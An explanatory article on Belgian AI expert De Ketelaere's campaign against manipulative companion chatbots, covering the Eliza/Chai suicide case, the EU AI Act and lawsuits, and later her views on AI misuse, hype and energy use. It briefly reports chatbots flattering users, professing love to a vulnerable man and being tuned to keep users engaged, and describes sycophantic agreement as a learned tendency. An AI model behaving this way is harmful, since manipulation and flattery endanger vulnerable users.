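Three days after La Libre's story, De Ketelaere published an open letter, "We are not ready for manipulative AI – urgent need for action", with four academics: the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Yves Poullet, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and Dewitte. They treated the death as an extreme case of a wider risk they called manipulation. People form a bond with anything that seems to talk to them as a person, often without noticing, and the bond makes them easier to influence.

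The letter therefore concludes that a notice saying "this is an AI system" is not enough legal protection, because most users react emotionally to a chatbot even though they know it is a program. Children and people who are lonely or depressed are most at risk, yet companies promise lonely people the most benefit. In response to the objection that humans write harmful things too, the letter points to the scale at which chatbots operate and notes that a person who had written Eliza's messages might have faced prosecution. It compares chatbots with medicines, as De Ketelaere does in her interview, and with cars, because the makers of both must test their products first.

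The signatories asked for public awareness campaigns, more responsible developers, research into AI's effects on fundamental rights, and a broad debate about the role AI should have in society. They also wanted lawmakers to strengthen the draft AI Act, which at the time did not treat chatbots as high-risk and banned manipulation only where physical or psychological harm could be shown. De Ketelaere had gone further in La Libre, where she wanted such chatbots classed as "unacceptable" or "high risk".

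Days earlier, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, had published a much more famous letter. It called on all laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Such a pause would not have affected Eliza, which ran on GPT-J, a 2021 model far smaller than GPT-4. The Belgian letter is about harm from weak systems already on people's phones, and it does not call for a pause.

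### Complaints under existing law

In an April complaint, without waiting for the AI Act, De Ketelaere and Dewitte asked the Belgian data protection authority to investigate Chai, restrict its use of personal data and fine it. The app was officially for people over 17 but did not check users' ages, and in a test conversation a bot behaved no differently when the user claimed to be 13. The privacy policy, in which they counted "may" and similar hedges 68 times, did not mention that the company processed the conversations themselves. They found no sign that Chai had assessed the risks beforehand, and said that engineers, ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and sociologists should have done so together with a sample of users. The human-AI translator works with the same groups, but here the argument was about a legal duty.

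*Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) followed in June and was addressed to the federal economy ministry. It relies on the general rule that products and services must be reasonably safe, and criticises Chai for advertising friendship without adequate warnings. The data protection authority does not appear to have published a decision on the first complaint.

Both complaints had to deal with production split among several parties, each of which could blame the others for any harm. *Companionship without privacy*, by the group that grew out of this work, explains that one company can control everything from the language model to the chatbot, but that Chai tuned EleutherAI's model, ran the app and left much of the bot-making to its community.

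### What the AI Act now requires

The final AI Act meets some of the letter's demands. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. These rules are broader than the 2023 draft, which covered only "subliminal" techniques and a narrower set of vulnerable groups.

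It is still not obvious that Article 5 would have applied to Eliza. A regulator would have to show that flattery and professions of love are manipulative techniques rather than the service the customer asked for, and that they lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. The second point is close to the question Verheyden could not get answered. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability*, a peer-reviewed analysis, finds the Act's definitions imprecise and its rules on manipulation incomplete, partly for this reason.

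Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The letter had called this measure insufficient. This requirement would have changed nothing for Pierre, who told his wife from the start that Eliza was a chatbot.

The duties for high-risk systems come closest to medicine-style testing, because they require risk management and checks before a system goes on sale. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Companion chatbots are not on the list. An app sold as therapy may count as a medical device, but Chai marketed its app as a source of friendship, so the Act does not meet De Ketelaere's demand on this point.

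That leaves the question of who pays when something goes wrong. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press calls for "conversational liability" on the grounds that the Act prohibits manipulation but rests on the assumption that compliance will prevent harm. On Pondering AI, De Ketelaere described a related difficulty, that AI can be a product in one case and a service in another. The EU's revised product liability directive removes some of this doubt by treating software as a product and recognising medically confirmed psychological harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

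### Later deaths and De Ketelaere's recent work

In her 2023 interview, De Ketelaere was less worried about ChatGPT than about platforms like Chai, because she thought OpenAI and Microsoft could not risk doing whatever they liked. However, the best-known later case involves ChatGPT. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, used it from September 2024 until his death by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, and DW's *OpenAI under fire* (2025) compares their lawsuit with a similar one by a mother in Florida.

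OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Haisma's report for the Dutch broadcaster EO, the company told the court that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. If true, this weakens the charge that OpenAI did nothing, but it also shows that a referral, like the one Chai added in 2023, may achieve little if the conversation continues.

There is still little research on the harms alleged in the lawsuits. A 2025 review in Psychiatric Times searched academic databases and news reports for harm from about thirty chatbots. It called the evidence "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody monitors such harm systematically. Individual cases can't make up for this lack of data. Chai claimed five million users in 2023. At the world average of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 450 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year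 even if the app had no effect. To find out whether companion chatbots raise or lower that number, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use them. Conversation records are still valuable because they show how a chatbot responds to someone in danger.

De Ketelaere now works on the subject through the Safe AI Companion Collective, which presses governments to apply existing law and informs schools and parents. She said on Pondering AI that she is not against companion chatbots, and compared them to a glass of wine, which most people can put down but some cannot at a difficult time in their lives. She argues that social media competed for attention, whereas these apps create an "intimacy economy" out of personal conversations. She admitted that she had not expected an ordinary tool like ChatGPT to produce the same attachment.

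De Ketelaere, who is still at Vlerick Business School, also gives a talk called "Don't Fall into the Chatbot Trap", based on two years of research and users' stories. Such stories can show how an attachment forms, but not how common it is. One of them is her own. She told Pondering AI that she began talking to her Google Assistant while writing her book at night, because nobody else was around, and that she was pleased when it talked back.

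## Warnings about misuse, ChatGPT hype and energy use

De Ketelaere worries about attachment to chatbots, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, she has also told business audiences that people will misuse AI on purpose, that companies expect too much of it and that it consumes too much energy. Only the organisers' descriptions of many of these talks are public, so her reasoning is clearest in her articles and interviews.

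### The good, the bad and the ugly

One such talk, on 12 October 2023 in Merelbeke, near Ghent, was titled "AI: The good, the bad and the ugly". Dwengo's *AI* (2023), the announcement for the evening, mentions misuse and manipulation but does not explain the title. A-Speakers, an agency that books De Ketelaere of Vlerick Business School for events, explains it in an undated description. The good is that AI is faster and more accurate than people, although the brain is still better on storage and energy use. The bad is the mistakes companies typically make, such as using training data that do not match the context, choosing the wrong learning algorithm or introducing unconscious bias. The ugly is intentional harm, such as fake news or computer-generated speech put into a faked video.

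Amazon's program that marked down women's CVs is an example of "the bad", and a fraudster using a cloned voice to ask an accountant for an urgent transfer is an example of "the ugly". The distinction is useful because better data can correct errors like Amazon's but won't prevent fraud. Some cases fall between the two categories. Chai, the company behind the Eliza chatbot, rewarded bots for keeping users talking, which can hurt people even if nobody makes a technical error or intends harm.

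For the "ugly" uses of AI, De Ketelaere calls for legal frameworks and "security by design", which means building in protection from the start. Such protection can stop an outsider from tampering with a bank's system, but it does much less against someone who runs a copy of voice-cloning software at home.

De Ketelaere wants to restrict access to some AI tools. In her March 2023 interview with Lovens, she said it was not normal that anyone could obtain an open-source chatbot and copy it endlessly. On Pondering AI, she described uploading ten photographs of herself to free software, which produced almost realistic pictures of her in any situation she liked. She said engineers who share such tools want to show what they can do and forget that people with "different moral standards" can use them too. She would put some tools back behind an API, an interface through which users send requests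 to a model that stays on the company's computers, so that the company can refuse a request or block a user.

De Ketelaere's account of OpenAI's history confuses letting people use a model with letting them download it. She said that version 2 was open and made deepfakes, that version 3 was available only through an API, and that version 3.5 was "wide open". But GPT-2 produced only text, and OpenAI held back the largest version for months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anybody could use ChatGPT, which began with GPT-3.5, but they couldn't download the model. OpenAI can therefore still block a fraudster who uses ChatGPT, but nobody can block one who has downloaded a model.

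Closing access would also hinder projects like the cucumber sorter in De Ketelaere's book, which Makoto Koike built with free algorithms. She partly accepts this objection. She proposed closing access only to certain AI tools, and when the podcast's host doubted that this would prevent harm, she agreed that it was "not as easy as that".

Her other remedy is better information. In *We need to take active steps towards an ethical AI*, an article for the Belgian business events company nexxworks, she proposed that AI products come with a leaflet like the one in a box of medicine. She dismissed codes of conduct and ethics boards as "ethics-washing" without real impact, and wanted responsibility to start at the top of a company rather than with its developers. Better information would help with the bad much more than with the ugly, because a fraudster does not want the victim to be well informed.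 The EU AI Act's rule that organisations must label the deepfakes they publish has the same weakness.

### Criminal use without a count

Police and researchers agree with De Ketelaere that criminals use AI. Olivier Bogaert of the Belgian Federal Police's computer crime unit said that fraudsters already use it to win their victims' trust before cheating them with fake messages, according to the broadcaster BRF. At the security fair Milipol Paris, Jérémy Kespite of Europol's Innovation Lab called AI a powerful enabler of fraud and large-scale, automated crime. Ana Isabel Barros, a scientist at the Dutch research institute TNO, said in a lecture on 8 July that criminal networks use AI more and more effectively (TNO, *Criminals are using AI smarter and smarter*, 2026).

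These are expert judgments rather than measurements. Neither the Belgian police nor Europol appears to publish a count of frauds committed with AI. Such a count would be difficult to make because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a well-written message, and police reports record what happened to the money rather than how the message was written.

Even a reliable count of fraud cases involving AI could mislead people about the harm AI causes. If every fraudster in Belgium switched to writing messages with a chatbot, the share of fraud involving AI would rise to 100%, but the number of victims might stay the same. To measure the harm, investigators would need to know whether AI lets criminals reach more people, succeed more often or take more from each victim. De Ketelaere is right that the problem exists, but its size remains unknown.

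### What De Ketelaere says about ChatGPT

In La Libre, De Ketelaere called ChatGPT and similar chatbots potentially "very interesting tools" for certain tasks, but objected to their release without testing. On Pondering AI, she said that she uses ChatGPT every day and that it saves her hours when she writes or translates text. She also described seeing a friend who kept asking ChatGPT questions until she asked him to put his phone away. She wanted him to think and disagree with her, whereas ChatGPT just apologises when she tells it that it is wrong.

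She attributed this behaviour to two "sliders" in the algorithm, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness, that engineers adjust. This is misleading, because a chatbot has no such controls. Companies train it on examples and on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the chatbot learns to give in, and engineers can't remove this tendency with a single setting.

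Her complaint about hype is better founded, and it was already familiar in Flanders before ChatGPT. In VLAIO's 2022 podcast, Célina Buyle said that even florists and garage owners came to her wanting to use AI. Some companies promised more than they could deliver, and their staff did the work AI was supposed to do by hand, behind the scenes.

The figures in De Ketelaere's own talks need similar caution. According to an older description, 80% of AI projects fail, and according to a newer one, only 25% of companies are "truly unlocking" AI's value. Neither description cites a source, and the figures aren't directly comparable because one is about projects and the other is about companies. For example, if each project independently had a 20% chance of success, a company that tried five would have a 67% chance of at least one success.

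### The ten commandments

De Ketelaere's advice to companies takes the form of "10 commandments". Projective Group's *10 commandments for successfully integrating AI in financial institutions* (2024) lists them as she presented them at one of the consultancy's events:

1. Put planet and people on a par with profit.
2. Understand AI's limits, because it is "just advanced statistics".
3. Stay critical of its results and aware of the context.
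4. Demand transparency, for example through "system cards" that explain how a model works, what data it uses and where it fails.
5. Prefer hybrid systems that include reasoning.
6. Accept that customers form relationships with technology, and set limits.
7. Start with a business problem rather than using AI for its own sake.
8. Improve the whole process, not isolated tasks.
9. Take responsibility now instead of waiting for the EU AI Act.
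10. Appoint AI translators who report directly to the chief executive.

The seventh and eighth are sensible however capable AI is, but the second is less convincing now. "Statistics" describes how a language model works but is a poor guide to what it can achieve, since the models that now prove theorems are statistical too.

In Altair's *Future Says S3E2*, De Ketelaere described hybrid AI at imec as combining a system built on experts' knowledge with one that learns from data, such as sensor readings. Companies have since trained language models to reason through a problem before answering, without a separate set of expert rules. A hybrid still makes sense where an ordinary program can check the model's answer. For example, a bank could let a language model read a loan application but use fixed rules to calculate the interest.

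De Ketelaere herself has doubts about the fourth commandment. On Pondering AI she said that almost everyone in her audiences has used ChatGPT but nobody has read its model card, a similar document. Specialists write these cards for other specialists, and she suspects that companies use them to escape blame by pointing out that the card mentioned the risk. A card therefore has to be readable to fulfil the commandment.

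The ninth has proved good advice, because a bank that waited for the rules on high-risk systems would still be waiting. Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *brAInfood* explained in August 2026 that several of the AI Act's deadlines have moved.

The tenth partly answers the objection that a translator has no power, because someone who reports to the chief executive can at least get a warning past a department that would rather not hear it. In the Altair interview, De Ketelaere adds that social skills matter more for this role than deep technical knowledge, because a translator must notice when somebody does not understand. But a translator with weak technical knowledge can also mislead the chief executive, as the Dutch police's experience with crime predictions suggests.

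A newer version of the talk, "Company Gains versus Cognitive Pains", treats the adoption of AI as settled. According to nexxworks, the question is now how people keep their judgment and sense of control as their work shifts from doing tasks to supervising systems that do them.

### The fear of another AI winter

According to several descriptions of her talks on generative AI, De Ketelaere shows how companies can avoid "another AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding. AI research went through one in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s. De Ketelaere was already working when the second ended. According to her agency's biography, AI went into a "winter sleep" while she worked for software companies and the internet attracted the money and talent.

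Nothing like that has happened since ChatGPT appeared. EcoCloud's *Prof. Babak Falsafi was consulted by the Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (2025) puts planned investments for the year at $75 billion for Alphabet, $86 billion for Amazon and $65 billion for Meta, a total of $226 billion. The spending continued in 2026. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) attributed part of an upward revision of U.S. growth to business investment driven by AI. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, Mols reported that more than 700 million people were using it every week, even though critics considered it unreliable and irresponsible hype.

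High investment does not rule out a winter, because investment is always high before it collapses. Investors could lose a lot of money if data centres earn less than they cost. But earlier winters hit a field that had few paying customers and depended heavily on research grants. Hundreds of millions of people would probably keep using chatbots if share prices fell, so a financial crash would look different from the winter De Ketelaere remembers.

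Her explanation of what might cause a new AI winter is also doubtful. The talk descriptions link a new winter to misuse, manipulation and irresponsible use, but earlier winters came mainly from disappointment that the systems could not do what researchers had promised. Misuse is still a good reason for rules, even if it doesn't drive investors away.

### What the 2% figure measures

On 9 November 2022 De Ketelaere told the European Science-Media Hub that AI and the internet of things (everyday devices connected to the internet) together caused about 2% of CO2 emissions, and that this share was growing. The interviewer added that airlines emit roughly as much. De Ketelaere gave no source, but the figure probably comes from common estimates for the entire digital sector, including telephones, televisions and networks, which are close to 2%.

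A share of emissions is also easy to confuse with a share of electricity. Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity. Their share of CO2 emissions is smaller, because most CO2 comes from fuel burned outside power stations, in cars, boilers and factories.

More recent figures allow a rough calculation for AI. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). IO+'s *AI’s energy addiction threatens climate targets* (2025) reports a research estimate that AI accounted for 20% of data centre electricity use, and a forecast that its share would approach 50% by the end of that year. The table assumes world electricity use of 31,000 terawatt-hours, average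 emissions of 0.45 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, and total CO2 emissions of 38 billion tonnes.

| 2025 | Terawatt-hours | Share of world electricity | Share of world CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| AI, at 20% of that | 97 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| AI, at 50% of that | 243 | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The table leaves out chip manufacturing and building construction, as well as the connected devices that De Ketelaere's figure includes. Even so, running AI in data centres caused far less than 2% of emissions in 2025, and even less when she spoke.

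She was right about the direction of energy use. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports that the IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 400 terawatt-hours. Emissions need not double along with electricity use, because they depend on how power companies generate the extra electricity. The strain on local grids comes sooner, as planned projects in places such as Texas and Denmark need far more power than the grids there can now supply.

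In its summary of the commandments, Projective Group also says that a single AI query can produce up to 11 grams of CO2. At the average used above, producing that much would take about 24 watt-hours of electricity. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, a hundredth of that amount. The 11-gram figure is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary question, though a long task or a video could well reach it.

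### Efficient hardware and the smart toothbrush

De Ketelaere said on Pondering AI that engineers have compared AI systems by accuracy for seventy years, and that greater accuracy has come from more data and more computing power. She believes known techniques could cut AI's energy use by 40 to 50%. Companies can start from an already trained model, prune a network by removing connections that hardly affect its answers, and train models by day, when solar power is plentiful. She also recommends brain-inspired chips that respond only to changes in an image rather than processing every pixel.

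In February 2021, when De Ketelaere ran imec's AI programme, imec's Jo De Boeck made a similar case in an article. He wrote that pruning alone can remove 30 to 50% of the calculations, and that imec had shown a chip ten times as efficient as existing digital ones. He also proposed energy labels for AI, like those on refrigerators. His figures for AI's emissions are less reliable. He gave 284 tonnes of CO2 for training one language model, but that estimate included a huge automated search for the best design. He also wrote that after about a million uses, using a model does more damage than training it. Together, these figures would put emissions at 284 grams per use, about 26 times the already high figure in the commandments.

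When De Ketelaere accepted her award from Computable in 2024, she said that energy-efficient solutions exist and only need wider use. On the podcast she blamed their limited use on the large technology companies, whose profits do not depend on promoting them. This is only half convincing, since these companies pay for their own electricity and save money by using less per calculation. The harder problem is that they also gain from selling more calculations. If engineers halve the energy per task and people run three times as many tasks, total consumption rises by half. According to EcoCloud's summary of the Swiss newspaper article, more efficient algorithms are also unlikely to solve the problem.

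This makes her other demand, to use AI only where it adds clear value, more important than the technical advice. At Ghent University, Mannens (2026) also asks, in *Could the success of AI make us consciously choose greener*, whether to prefer greener AI to bigger AI. De Ketelaere has given two versions of the principle. The first commandment puts planet and people on a par with profit, but on Pondering AI she compared a company's priorities to a cake that needs turning over, with the planet first, then people, and profit last. The first version would allow a company to weigh profit against harm to the climate, while the second would require it to reject a profitable system that causes such harm.

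The electric toothbrush in De Ketelaere's book, a Colgate model with sensors, is a weak example of AI's energy use, because a small chip that runs for a few minutes a day uses hardly any energy. It is a better example of a privacy problem. In 2022 she complained that people start using such toothbrushes without reading what happens to their data.

Buyle, who shares De Ketelaere's doubts about the toothbrush, gave VLAIO an example of AI that could save energy. Companies with many freezers use AI to cool them a little further when their solar panels produce a lot of power, so that they need less from the grid later. These companies can check on their electricity bills whether the system saves more energy than it uses.
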